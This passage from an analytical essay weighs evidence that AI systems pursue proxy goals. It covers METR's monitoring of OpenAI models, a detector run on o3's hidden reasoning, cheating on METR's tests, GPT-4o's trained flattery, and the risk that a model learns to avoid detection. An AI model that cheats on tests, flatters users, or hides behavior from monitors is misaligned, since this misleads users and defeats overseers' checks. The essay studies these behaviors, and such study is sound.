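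Choices about safeguards also affect what people will know later. METR praises OpenAI for not training its models to make their written reasoning look good, and for monitoring internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be a worse sign, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. I doubt that many companies would welcome this warning, but the booking experiment makes it hard to dismiss.

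### Why these records are stronger

To show that a trained system found a route by itself, researchers need to know what people told it to do and what they rewarded. They need a record of what it actually did. They should also be able to run it again with one thing changed, because otherwise a simpler explanation, such as demand from users, may fit just as well. The cases differ in how far they meet this standard:

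| Case | What people asked for | Record of behavior | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube before 2019 | Watch time | Videos watched, without the recommendations shown | No |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Known in outline | Company's account, employees, users' complaints | Not by outsiders |
| Simulated users | Known in full | Whole conversations | Yes, with public code |
| o3 on METR's tests | Instructions known, training private | Transcripts | Tests yes, training no |

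METR has also had some access to a model's hidden reasoning, which no outsider has had for a feed. OpenAI ran a detector written by METR on o3's hidden reasoning from 2,752 of METR's past queries, then sent back the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. The flagged reasoning matched what the model had openly described.

Even the best of these records has gaps. METR's two ways of finding cheating each missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates are probably higher. How realistic the simulated users are depends on the models that play them.

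These cases are therefore a better place than Facebook and YouTube to start looking for evidence that machines optimize proxies in ways their makers didn't intend. Recommender systems show how a company behaves over years when its main metric is rising and its own researchers object. Laboratory experiments with simulated users can't show that. The feeds also involve millions of real people who adapt to what the system rewards, as well as publishers and political parties that do so professionally.

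GPT-4o belongs to both groups. OpenAI had hired many people from technology companies that try to keep users on their screens, and by 2025 it was judging ChatGPT partly by whether people came back the next day, as those companies judge a feed. GPT-4o learned to flatter users in training, and the flattering version then won an A/B test.
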